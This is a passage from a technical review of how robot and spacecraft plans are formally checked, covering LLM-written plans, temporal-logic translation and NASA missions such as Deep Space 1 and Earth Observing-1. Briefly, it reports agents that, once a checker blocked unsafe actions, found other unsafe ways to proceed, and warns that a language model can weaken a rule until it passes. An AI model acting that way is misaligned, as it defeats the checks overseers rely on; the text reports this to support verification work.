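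In one example, two robots have to fetch two items. The first schedule fails because a closed door blocks the way to both. The motion planner returns the places the robots cannot reach and the object in their way, and the program turns this into a rule that the door must move first. In the next schedule, the robots have paths to follow but need more time than planned. The motion planner returns the necessary delays and durations, and the scheduler uses them to produce a schedule that works.

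This feedback gives the planner more information than a forbidden beginning does. In the factory, the corresponding rule would be "leave 10 time units between Work steps or run Cooldown", and a planner given this rule would not have to try Cooldown in the wrong places. Such rules are easier to derive for paths because the motion planner can record which object the path hit, whereas a model checker's counterexample is a list of steps, any of which may have caused the failure.

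The rules must also not exclude schedules that would work, so Tosello and colleagues make each rule apply only when the same group of movements takes place without interference from others. Each rule also allows the scheduler to avoid the problem by moving an obstacle, starting a movement earlier or giving it more time.

They tested the loop on 132 two-dimensional problems with up to three robots and a 30-minute limit. The most successful combination of scheduler and motion planner solved about 88 of them, averaged over three runs. It learned about 13 rules per problem and spent 87% of its time on motion planning. As in the work of Panjkovic and colleagues, most of the effort therefore goes into turning a schedule that looks right into one the machine can carry out.

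Their guarantees are also similar. Any schedule the program returns satisfies all constraints and comes with collision-free paths. The program can miss a solution, because the motion planner explores movements at random and may run out of time before finding a path that exists. When there seem to be no schedules left to try, the program doubles the time for each motion search, discards the rules it has learned and starts again. It also plans the paths of robots that move at the same time one after another, which is faster but can overlook solutions that require them to cooperate.

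The motion planner searches for one set of paths that works and assumes that the robots will follow it. It does not account for a robot that drives more slowly than planned or stops without a command. To cover such cases, the schedule would still need to be checked against all behaviours of a platform model.

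## How are plans written by language models checked?

A classical planner builds its plan from the actions in the planning model, so the plan obeys that model unless the planner has a bug. A language model writes a plan one word or part of a word at a time, and nothing in that process forces the plan to fit a formal model. Often there is no formal model yet, only a description of the task in English, which a language model has to turn into actions, goals and rules before a program can check the plan.

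*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety for plans written by language models. No method it covers combines reliable verdicts, the ability to handle long plans, faithful translation from English and a high rate of completed tasks. The review gives its lowest evidence rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow area.

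### Checking a plan after or during writing

In the simplest arrangement, a validator such as VAL checks the finished plan. If the plan fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again. The validator can only check a plan it can read. In the benchmark *LexiCon* (2025), about half of the plans that DeepSeek R1 wrote for block-stacking problems with five or ten constraints did not follow the required format, while the share for OpenAI's o3 never exceeded 3%. The researchers replaced each unreadable action with the most similar one in the planning model, so the validator may have checked a slightly different plan from the one R1 wrote.

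Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, run the validator while the model is still reasoning. Their program pauses the model, up to 20 times, when it writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". On a temporary copy of the text so far, the model writes out the plan that its reasoning implies. VAL checks this draft, and the program reacts to the result:

| VAL's result | Reaction |
|---|---|
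| The draft is valid | Stop and return the draft as the plan |
| The draft breaks no rule but does not reach the goal yet | Let the model continue |
| The draft breaks a rule | Add the error message to the model's reasoning |
| The same error appears three times in a row | Tell the model to rethink the whole plan |

Stopping early helps because a reasoning model can find a correct plan and then replace it with a wrong one. The largest model failed on 32 of 100 elevator problems, and in 27 of those an earlier draft had been valid. The drafts matched a person's reading of the reasoning at 87.5% of the 128 points that Xu and colleagues examined. A wrong draft can trigger a needless correction, but it cannot make VAL accept an invalid plan.

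They tested three versions of DeepSeek R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 500 problems:

| Method | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Feedback on finished plans, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Feedback during reasoning | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Both | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

With the mid-sized model, feedback on finished plans worked better than interrupting. Combining the two worked best at every model size. With the largest model, the combination was also faster on average than a single attempt without feedback, taking 116 seconds instead of 132.

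Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 500 problems. Xu and colleagues think their method is more useful where a validator exists but no ready-made planner does, such as in a household simulator. In that simulator, the middle model's success rate rose from 20% to 69% with both kinds of feedback.

A model may still fail to find good steps after a checker rejects its bad ones. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a checker blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions with software tools. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

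### Training a model on the validator's verdicts

In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the validator to improve the model itself. They trained three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a robot's own computer.

To make training problems, they started with a solved problem and added a safety rule that the existing plan broke. They kept the problem only if another plan could reach the goal and obey the rule. For example, if the existing plan tightens nut 2 before nut 1, the new rule could require nut 1 to come first. The models first learned from correct plans for such problems. They then wrote four plans per problem, and the validator's verdict determined each plan's score:

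| Verdict | Score |
|---|---|
| Unreadable | −1 |
| Contains an action that is impossible at that point | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Breaks a safety rule | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Does not reach the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Success | 1 |

Within each range, a plan scores higher the closer it gets to the goal. Training then makes higher-scoring plans more likely.

Before training, none of the three models solved any of the 200 test problems. They solved 59% to 67% after learning from correct plans and 70.5% to 76% after training with scores. When the smallest model learned only from plans without safety rules, 80% of its plans that reached the goal broke a rule, compared with 0.8% when it learned from examples in which the rule changed the plan.

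GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no special training for these tasks, solved 26.5% and 31% of them. All models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, so the test probably understates what the two large models can do. These two almost never broke a safety rule, and most of their failures came from impossible actions.

About a quarter of the trained models' plans still fail, so a validator has to check every plan before a robot runs it. Even a plan that passes may fail on the robot. In block-stacking trials with a robot arm, 36 plans from two versions of the smallest language model passed VAL-style checks, but the arm could not complete 9 of them because it placed a block imprecisely or the stack was beyond its reach. The planning model did not include the arm's precision or reach.

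### When a language model writes the planning problem

In another approach, the language model translates the task into PDDL and an ordinary planner produces the plan. The plan satisfies the problem as written in PDDL, but if the translation is wrong, a validator that uses the same file will still pass the plan.

Dantas and colleagues report results from Planetarium, a benchmark for this kind of translation. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote PDDL in the correct format 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its problems had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A planner would have produced valid plans for many of the problems with the wrong meaning.

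*Training the Orchestrator* (2026) divides the translation among several language-model agents, and Fast Downward then does the planning. The agents may use only PDDL features that Fast Downward supports. It does not support durative actions, so the agents are instructed to represent time as numbered steps. With 10-minute steps, a 90-minute drive would occupy nine consecutive steps. The instructions also ban shortcuts such as an action that adds a penalty when a rule is broken, because the planner could then choose a plan that breaks the rule.

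A language model can help when the goal and the planning model use different words. In Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues' *EvoPlan* (2026), a goal might ask for something "heated" when the planning model only has an action called "toast". Their program uses a language model to match the words and write the plan, then checks the plan with VAL. It solved 98% to 100% of block-stacking problems with such mismatches, while Fast Downward solved none. When the words matched, Fast Downward did as well or better. A mistake in matching the words can also produce a valid plan for the wrong goal.

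### From an English deadline to a verdict

Suppose an operator writes, "Switch the motor heating off within 10 minutes of the end of a drive." To check this rule, a program needs it as a formula in temporal logic. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on". LTL describes only order. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and measured quantities, so F[0,10] can mean "at some moment in the next 10 minutes". The correct formula is:

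*G (drive_ends → F[0,10] heating_off)*

Here, drive_ends is true at the moment a drive ends, and heating_off is true whenever the heating is off. In the time-triggered rover plan, the drive ends at 13:35. Plan A switches the heating off at 13:40. Plan B leaves it on until 15:10, after the rover has sent its pictures. The checker finds that drive_ends is true only at 13:35, then looks for a moment between 13:35 and 13:45 when the heating is off. Plan A passes because it has such a moment, while plan B fails because its heating stays on throughout those ten minutes.

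Each of these mistranslations lets both plans pass. Times are in minutes, and the plan begins at 10:30 with the heating off.

| Wrong formula | Why plan B passes |
|---|---|
| F[0,10] heating_off | The 10 minutes run from the start of the plan, when the heating is still off |
| G (drive_ends → F heating_off) | The formula has no deadline |
| G (drive_ends → F[0,600] heating_off) | The translator wrote 600 seconds, and the checker reads 600 minutes |
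| G (drive_complete → F[0,10] heating_off) | The plan calls this event drive_ends, so drive_complete is never true and the rule never applies |

All four are well-formed formulas, so they pass a format check. An engineer can catch them by testing each new formula on a plan it should reject, such as plan B.

### How accurate are the translations?

Language models make these mistakes in practice. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested ChatGPT on five ambiguous sentences and asked for a formula for each possible reading. Eleven of the 14 formulas ChatGPT produced matched a correct reading. The main error was attaching a condition to the wrong moment or interval, as in the first row of the table above.

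Wrong names were the main problem in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), where each formula had to use names from a given list. GPT-4o often used names not on it. A program can easily catch an unlisted name, but it can't detect that a listed name refers to the wrong thing. *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most research on translation leaves out physical units, numerical thresholds and time conversions, so the accuracy figures from that research don't cover mistakes like the 600 minutes.

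*LTLGuard* (2026) improved the translations of small models by restricting their output to well-formed formulas and showing them similar examples. The table compares how often models got the format and the meaning right:

| Test | Correct format | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writing PDDL, reported by Dantas and colleagues | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o with five examples, in *NeuroNL2LTL* | 78.2% | 14.7% |
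| Mistral-Nemo-12B alone, in *LTLGuard* | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B with help, in *LTLGuard* | 92.8% | 67.1% |

These models are old or small. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested more recent models, which translated most requirements correctly within a few attempts and without special training. They did best when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time span, as the heating rule does. They failed on a few requirements even after repeated attempts, and people's ratings of how hard a requirement was did not always predict these failures.

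Some accuracy figures depend on a language model's judgment. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) counts a formula as correct if it is identical to the reference or if another language model judges that the two mean the same. A purely logical comparison was impractical because a correct formula could use different names from the reference.

### Model checking with generated rules

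*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate a plan into a state machine and its goal into the formula F(goal). The state machine has a variable for each fact and a counter for the next action. The model checker NuSMV then tests whether the state machine satisfies the formula. This test is weaker than the usual definition of a valid plan, which requires the goal to hold at the end. F(goal) is true if the goal holds at any moment, so a plan that reaches the goal and then undoes it would pass.

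They compared this method with simply asking the same language model whether the plan was valid:

| Model and method | Correct verdicts | Invalid plans among those passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model checking | 52.1% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 80.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5, model checking | 95.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The direct answers were more accurate for both models and took half the time or less. The figures also leave out translations that NuSMV could not process, 35% of GPT-4o's and 7% of GPT-5's. Counting those as errors lowers GPT-5's accuracy with model checking to about 89%.

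Model checking adds a state machine and a formula that an engineer can inspect. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's state machines passed without fully matching the original plan, so this inspection is necessary.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, tried to make the rule independent of the plan. Their system lets farmers give a robot instructions in English:

1. Claude writes a mission, which is a plan made of the robot's available actions.
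2. A separate Claude agent, which does not see the mission, writes an LTL formula for the same instructions.
3. A program generates example runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the instructions. If they do not, Claude rewrites the formula.
4. The model checker SPIN tests whether every run of the mission satisfies the formula. If one does not, Claude rewrites the mission.

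They tried 14 sets of instructions five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. The system succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts with precise wording, 19 of 25 with vaguer wording and all 20 with instructions from farmers. The example runs in step 3 revealed one ambiguity, a request for two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree or two.

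One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field that measures about 285 by 275 feet. The system had these measurements, but the formulas described the order of tasks and had no rule about the field's edge. The results list a 300-foot planting mission as successful in all five attempts. Two agents that translate the same mistaken request can agree and still send the robot out of the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need rules that apply to every mission.

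Dantas and colleagues found that existing systems for verifying language-model plans handle 5 to 30 actions, and they consider exhaustive model checking infeasible for plans with hundreds of actions. This seems too pessimistic for finished plans that are simple lists of actions. Viehmann and colleagues' program handled 300 actions, although it used a small platform model and searched for only one acceptable behaviour. Plans with many branches, or plans that an agent changes as it goes, are much harder to check.

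### A second language model as the check

Some requirements can't be usefully written as formulas. In Lee, Wang and colleagues' *U-Define* (2026), users mark each requirement as a hard rule or a soft preference. A model checker tests the hard rules, and a language model judges preferences such as "keep a relaxing pace". A language model can also be very accurate on short plans with clear rules, as GPT-5's direct answers showed in the study by Ramani and colleagues.

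A language model's verdict on a plan is a prediction, without a counterexample or proof. Lee and colleagues list known biases in language models used as judges, including sensitivity to the order, appearance and length of the text. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to review it. Zuzuárregui and Carpin used a judge from a different company from the planner's for this reason, but models from different companies can still misread a sentence in the same way.

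It is even harder to judge from images whether a robot has succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 detectors based on vision-language models. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found that language models were very good at deciding whether a single statement was true. But when they had to judge a rule about time, stating the rule more precisely or adding its formula did not reliably improve their answers. It therefore makes sense to have a language model label the facts, such as "the heating is off", and have an ordinary program check whether they meet a deadline.

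### Limits on a robot's path

A plan can contain the right actions in the right order and still take a robot too close to someone. Nukapotula and colleagues also check the path, using STL rules derived from recordings of robots and cars. The recordings showed only acceptable behaviour, so the researchers altered them to make bad examples, for instance by increasing the speed. A search program then looked for rules that separated the good examples from the bad. The 17 rules it produced from recordings of robots on sidewalks include a minimum clearance of 0.48 metres at all times.

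Before the robot performs an action, navigation software turns the action into a series of positions. If these positions break a rule, the robot does not perform the action and the planner looks for a new plan. While the robot moves, a monitor checks the measured values. In a simulated factory with 9 to 15 people walking around, the robot completed its route in all five missions but collided with someone in one of them, when a dense group left it no acceptable way through. In a driving simulator, rules derived from driving recordings cut collisions from 14 to 4.

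The derived rules measure safety only roughly. When Nukapotula and colleagues tested the sidewalk rules on data from another simulator, the rules flagged 52% of 1,696 contacts with people and 22% of periods without contact. In tests with a real robot, a simple distance monitor with a 1-metre limit replaced the derived rules.

In *T3 Planner* (2025), a language-model planner gives the robot a list of positions, each with a time, and a checker calculates a score that is negative if the list breaks an STL rule. The planner then assigns new times. This can enforce a deadline, but the check uses only the listed positions, so a robot that is clear of an obstacle at two consecutive positions could still hit it in between.

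### Which checks cover time?

Most of these studies check only the order of actions:

| Study | What the check covers |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, SafeInferCom | Order of actions |
| Xu and colleagues, SLoSa | Order of actions, equipment the robot must not use |
| Ramani and colleagues | Order of actions |
| Zuzuárregui and Carpin | Order of actions, choices that depend on sensor readings |
| *Training the Orchestrator* | Numbered time steps, durations as numbers of steps, resource limits |
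| Nukapotula and colleagues | Order of actions, speed and distances along the path |
| *T3 Planner* | Positions with times |

STL can express deadlines, but EvoPlan's search rarely chose rules with a time window and mostly found limits that apply at every moment. EvoPlan's rule language also allows a minimum battery charge. None of the seven checks covers a machine that changes state on its own after a certain time, such as the rover's heater, so all seven could accept the drive at 12:15.

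### Language models and timed automata

*UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to closing this gap. It connects Claude to the model checker UPPAAL, so that Claude can write and edit timed automata, run checks and explain the counterexamples.

In one session, a user asked whether a conveyor belt sorted its boxes correctly. Red boxes should travel to the end, and a piston should push black boxes off the belt. When a sensor detects a black box, the controller starts a timer and moves the piston after 75 time units. Boxes can be as little as 10 units apart, so a second black box could restart the timer before the first reached the piston. The first box would then pass the piston without being pushed off. UPPAAL confirmed the fault, and Claude gave each black box its own timer. The session took 17 minutes.

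In a study of network schedules, Claude predicted that messages would miss their deadline in 1 of 64 cases, but UPPAAL found a second. Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model can write a rule that is always true, or weaken a rule until it passes. They recommend trusting a rule only after it has failed on a deliberately broken version of the UPPAAL model. In the conveyor session, for example, they removed some of the timers to check that UPPAAL would report the fault.

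The seven case studies are encouraging, but each was a single session, and the people who judged the results also develop UPPAAL. All seven involved checking models of systems rather than robot plans written by a language model.

An engineer could combine the two by having a language model write both a plan and a draft of the platform model, then running Panjkovic and colleagues' check on them. The engineer would also need to compare the draft platform model with the machine separately, because the language model could make the same mistake in both files. For example, if it assumed in both that the rover's motors stay warm permanently, the drive at 12:15 would pass the check.

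## What did formal checks find on earlier spacecraft and rovers?

A platform check on a plan relies on the executive sending each command at its planned time. In May 1999, the executive on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft stopped partway through a plan and did not send the command to end engine thrust. Two years earlier, a model checker had found an error of the same kind in another part of that executive.

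### Remote Agent and its executive

Remote Agent, the software in control of Deep Space 1, took goals from operators, such as an hour of navigation work every day and at most 12 hours of engine thrust. It had three main parts. A planner turned these goals into a flexible plan, and an executive broke the plan's tasks into commands (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*). A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to find faults and suggest repairs.

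The executive ran many tasks at once, and their steps could interleave in a huge number of orders. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes how a NASA group used the model checker SPIN in April and May 1997 to check the part of the executive that stops tasks from interfering with each other. If a task needs the camera on, it first locks the property "camera on" in a table so that no other task can switch the camera off. A monitoring task sleeps until this table or the record of the spacecraft's state changes. It then compares the two, and if a locked property no longer holds, it interrupts the tasks that depend on that property.

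The group rewrote about 3,000 lines of LISP by hand as 500 lines in SPIN's modelling language, with only a few tasks and properties so that the search could finish. They checked two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- *G (property_broken → F tasks_informed)*, meaning that whenever a locked property breaks, the tasks that depend on it eventually find out.

SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most 20 seconds. The work revealed five errors. One broke the first requirement, because an interruption could end a task while it was releasing a lock. Three broke the second requirement, and the fifth only made some code run twice. Remote Agent's programmers said that testing would probably not have found the errors.

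One of the three errors was in the monitoring task, which could go to sleep just after something had happened:

| Step | Monitoring task | Rest of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the table with the spacecraft's state and finds no conflict | |
| 2 | Checks a counter, sees no new event and decides to sleep | |
| 3 | | A property breaks, the counter goes up and a wake-up signal goes out |
| 4 | Goes to sleep, having missed the signal | |

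The group suggested putting steps 2 and 4 into a critical section, a stretch of code that the system cannot interrupt, so that step 3 could no longer run between them.

### The deadlock in space

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. The next morning, the engine was still running when it should have stopped. The spacecraft was healthy, but two threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) in Remote Agent's executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the experiment had met about 70% of its objectives by then. The team ended the run and found the cause that afternoon.

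The cause was the pattern in the table above. One thread checked a counter and found no new event, but an event arrived before the thread began to wait. In the 1997 case, a later event could still have woken the monitoring task. In space, the next event had to come from the second thread, which was waiting for the first, so neither could continue.

The two errors had the same form but were in different pieces of code. The programmers wrote the second piece after the 1997 study had ended, so even a complete check of the 1997 executive would have missed the second error. Havelund and colleagues add that they had aimed to try out model checking and lacked the resources to model the whole executive. A proof about a component covers only the version that was modelled. However, somebody could have used the known error pattern to search the new code for other places that check a counter and then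 wait.

On the Friday after the failure, the same NASA group received the executive's source code without being told where the error was. One team read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second team, which did not know what the first suspected, wrote a small model of those lines in Java, and a translator converted it into input for SPIN. By Sunday, the group had found the deadlock with SPIN. The test was not quite blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. The test is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a specific suspicion within days, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error in the full executive without a suspicion to narrow the search.

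Over 300 hours of ground tests on the flight system testbed had missed the deadlock. Nayak and colleagues report that the two threads had run this race thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. More tests of the same kind might not have helped, because the testers could not control the order in which the threads ran. A model checker tries every order the model allows, however unlikely.

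The team wrote a fix within hours, but the mission's managers did not send it to the spacecraft because nobody had tested it enough. They judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur in a six-hour run, and on 21 May Remote Agent met its remaining objectives. A review board had been similarly cautious in the months before flight, rejecting 18 of 66 requests to change the software. Each change would have required repeating tests on scarce equipment, so an error found late could easily stay in the code.

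The second run also had a fault, in which a message about the engine's state was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent. The agent's record of the engine's state no longer matched the real one, but the mismatch did no harm. Bernard and colleagues say that resending such readings at regular intervals would have prevented it.

### Testing the planner

NASA relied mainly on tests to check Remote Agent's planner. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reports that a program checked the planner's plans against a logical description derived from its own model and against the mission's flight rules. The first check can find plans that violate the model, but finding errors in the model itself requires an independent source, such as the flight rules.

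The testers could not try every combination of goals and conditions, so they chose cases in which every pair of parameter values occurred at least once. This exposed most of the planner's recorded problems, but more appeared in early 1999. In most of these, the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan before its time ran out. One such failure depended on a combination of three values, which tests that cover all pairs can miss: the engine's start time, the time until the next navigation window and the spacecraft's turn time. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour.

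With little time left, the team concentrated on when the planner might have to make a new plan. A two-day experiment has 172,800 possible start times, counted in seconds. The engineers worked out by hand 25 points at which the plan's structure would change, and tested 88 start times at, near or between them. They found two new bugs, estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of start times, and prepared a procedure for those failures. The method resembles the regions of a timed automaton, which also group times that lead to the same behaviour. But the engineers chose the 25 boundaries from their knowledge of the model and had no proof that they had found them all.

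### The K9 rover's executive

K9 was an experimental rover at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its executive, about 8,000 lines of Java, ran plans made of nested blocks and tasks with time windows. In *Experiment on Verification of a Planetary Rover Controller*, Akhavan, Bensalem and colleagues tested whether the executive carries out a plan as the plan language prescribes. This is the reverse of the platform check, because it tests the software against the plan.

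They did this in three steps:

1. Translate the plan into timed automata that allow exactly its correct runs. If a block must end 2 to 4 time units after it begins, for example, the executive may report success at 3 but not at 5.
2. Turn the result into an observer that accepts exactly the incorrect runs. This reversal is impossible for some timed automata, but it works for these because they are deterministic, so each sequence of timed events leads to only one state.
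3. Run the observer together with a model of the executive. Any run that both allow is an error in the executive.

Akhavan and colleagues list four of the plans they tried:

| Plan | Blocks and tasks | States in the plan's model | States in the executive's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 127 | 323 |
| B | 3 | 196 | 771 |
| C | 6 | 164,391 | 3,269 |
| D | 6 | 1,617 | 4,172 |

Plans C and D have the same structure and differ only in their time windows, yet C's model is about 100 times larger. One likely reason is that D's first task almost always fails. It cannot start until 1 time unit after the executive reaches it, but it must end by that same moment, so it can succeed only if it takes no time. The tasks that depend on it therefore rarely run.

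The executive's model behaved correctly on every plan, including D. Correct behaviour includes reporting a failure when a task misses its window, so the model can pass even if the rover achieves nothing. Akhavan and colleagues took each plan as given, but they point out that the same automata could show whether a plan can succeed.

The result depends on their hand-written model of the executive. They left out the database and the component that checks conditions on the rover's state, and assumed both worked. They call this modelling the hardest part of the experiment and warn that the model may not match the code exactly. A clean result would also be more convincing if the observer had first detected the fault in a deliberately broken executive.

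Engineers can also use the observer without that model, by recording the real executive's events with their times and checking each recording. This tests the actual code, including the parts the model left out, but covers only the runs that are recorded. Akhavan and colleagues report that earlier tests of this kind on K9 gave encouraging results.

### Layers of checks on Earth Observing-1

The satellite Earth Observing-1 carried a planner that could change the satellite's observation schedule, for instance to take more pictures of an erupting volcano. The full software began commanding observations in January 2004 and remained in use until 2017. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes how the team prepared it with design reviews, tests and repeated safeguards. The planner worked on a scale of tens of minutes, and the executive, which carried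 out the plans, worked on a scale of seconds. Below them, the satellite's existing flight software could reject dangerous commands from any source.

Engineers for each part of the satellite listed ways in which the new software could do damage, over 80 in all by Chien's count. They then added safeguards in as many layers as was practical. Here are two of the hazards:

| Layer | Instrument stays on too long | Instrument faces the sun |
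|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that a timely "off" command follows each "on" | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| Planner | Plans "on" and "off" as a pair | Plans turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switches the instrument off at the limit | Blocks turns while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into a safe state |

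Some of the executive's checks were generated from the planner's model. If the model required a free file on the data recorder, which could hold 63 files, a program generated code that tested for one just before recording began. Such checks catch changes that occur after planning, but not errors in the model. Cichy and colleagues give an example in which, according to a comment, an instrument's cover must be open, but both the planner's rule and the generated check require it to be closed. If the rule is wrong, the check won't detect the error because it was generated from that rule.

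To find errors in the model, the team compared the planner's command sequences with those that operators had written for the same past observations. A difference in order could reveal a constraint that the model lacked.

Testing every combination of conditions was out of the question. Even with only two values per parameter, there would have been 2³⁶ cases, or about 69 billion, each taking a few hours. The team started from a typical week of operations and varied it in three ways:

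- The baseline tests used the expected values.
- The random tests drew values from bell curves around the expected ones, so that about 95% were normal or still acceptable. Other versions favoured extreme values. A ground contact, for example, normally ended about 10 minutes after it began, but in an extreme test it could end at any time.
- The environmental tests also changed the satellite's state during the run, with faults and other events that the planner's model did not include.

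In six months, the team simulated more than six years of operations. A new version could fly only after a simulated year without a failure on ordinary computers, a month on test boards that ran the satellite's operating system and a week on the flight testbeds. During the tests, a separate safety monitor checked the commands for violations. Its developers had not seen the planner's or executive's models, so it was less likely to repeat mistakes in them.

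### What went wrong in orbit

Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, describe four problems from the first years of operation:

| Date | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | A timing bug in the flight software made a completed step look like a failure | The executive blocked one image analysis and the planner cancelled another |
| July 2004 | The executive's model required a correct radio voltage before the radio was switched on | The executive refused to start the transmission or erase the stored images |
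| January 2005 | Operators switched the radio on for an unplanned contact | The planner cancelled the next planned contact |
| February 2005 | A busy processor delayed the report that a cover had closed | The executive sent the "close" command again |

None of the four endangered the satellite, but the first three kept it from doing some of its work. In July, the operators had to start the transmission by hand. The executive blocked the erasure of the images, which was useful because they had not yet reached the ground.

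The July rule could never work, because the voltage reading is valid only when the radio is on. The tests missed this because the testbed had no radio, and its simulator always gave the reading for a radio that was on. A model checker could have found in moments that no transmission could start, but only if the platform model made the reading depend on whether the radio was on. An engineer who assumed the reading was always valid would have built the same mistake into the formal model. Tran and colleagues say that modelling errors were the most common type of error in orbit, and that many escaped the tests because the simulators behaved differently from the satellite.

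### One model for several jobs

Both spacecraft used more than one description of the same hardware. Bernard and colleagues found that parts of Remote Agent's models could be based on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. The European framework of Bozzano, Cimatti and Roveri avoids this because all its parts use the same platform model.

Planning, validation, monitoring and diagnosis then all work on sets of possible states, as in conformant planning. Suppose the model includes a valve that may be working or stuck closed. During execution, the software compares the sensor readings with the states the plan could have produced. If the plan commands the valve to open but the sensor shows no flow, only the states with a stuck valve remain, so the software diagnoses a stuck valve. The framework can then search for a new plan from those states.

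Using one model for both planning and monitoring keeps them consistent, but an error in the model affects both. If the model describes the valve incorrectly, the planner may choose a bad action and the monitor may not detect the problem. Earth Observing-1's safety monitor was developed without the planner's model, so errors in that model would not automatically carry over to the monitor. A project could use a shared model and add a small independent monitor for the most dangerous hazards.

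Researchers in France applied formal models to the functional layer, the software that directly controls a robot's sensors and motors. GenoM, a tool from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, generates this layer as modules with a standard structure. The researchers translated the modules into BIP, a language that describes each component's behaviour, the interactions allowed between components and their priorities. An analysis tool can search the BIP model for deadlocks, and an engine runs the same model on the robot and blocks any interaction the model does not allow. This approach removes much of the hand translation that made the Remote Agent and K9 studies slow and uncertain, but the code inside each module still needs its own tests.

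### What formal analysis and testing each caught

The Remote Agent records allow a rough comparison of effort and results:

| Method | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN before flight, on 3,000 lines | 12 person-weeks of modelling and about a week of checking | Four concurrency errors and one inefficiency |
| SPIN after flight, on about 700 lines | One weekend | The deadlock |
| Formal test programme for the whole system | Four half-time engineers for six months | Many of the 580 problem reports filed over two years |

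The 580 reports also include change requests and problems that developers found themselves, so dividing them by the testers' hours would be misleading. Of the planner's 233 reports, about 45% concerned its model of the spacecraft and less than 10% concerned its search engine. Tests were good at exposing wrong durations, missing constraints and searches that took too long. SPIN found errors that depended on the exact order of steps in concurrent code, and the tests were unlikely to trigger these errors.

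Bernard and colleagues concluded that future projects should use formal methods on the reasoning engines and the executive. These components stay the same from mission to mission, so several projects can share the cost of checking them, while each spacecraft needs a new model. This advice makes sense for the deadlock, but it leaves the models to reviews and tests, even though the planner had far more reported problems in its models than in its engine.

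Chien's survey of NASA missions shows that the projects spent most of their effort on testing and on reviews by people. With a few exceptions, their formal methods consisted of static analysers, programs that look for suspicious code without running it. This was also true of the planner for Perseverance. He gives four reasons:

- Someone has to write formal descriptions of the system and its requirements, and these can be wrong too.
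- Spacecraft combine geometry, continuous resources and several time scales, which many formal languages handle poorly.
- A complete search often takes too much computation.
- Few engineers have the necessary expertise.

Even thorough testing leaves defects, so a better method is still needed. Chien cites 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the Space Shuttle's highly tested flight software. At that rate, the more than 100,000 lines of new software on Earth Observing-1 would have contained about ten defects. He suggests that a model checker can still search part of the state space for violations when a complete search is impossible. Like testing, a partial search cannot prove that no errors remain, but it can cover many more behaviours in the same time.

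## How are the plans that Perseverance runs on Mars checked?

Perseverance has run plans from two AI planners, and engineers check them in different ways. The On Board Planner, a search program on the rover, has scheduled the rover's activities since 5 October 2023. It makes new schedules many times a day, with no time to send them to Earth for approval, so the mission tested the software thoroughly instead of proving each schedule safe. In December 2025, Anthropic's language model Claude planned the routes for two drives. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, could simulate and review each route before any commands left Earth.

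### How the scheduler fills a day

Operators send the rover a plan file with up to 100 activities, each with a priority and constraints. As Parjan and Gaines describe it, the scheduler then works like this:

1. Select a limited number of the highest-priority activities that have not run yet.
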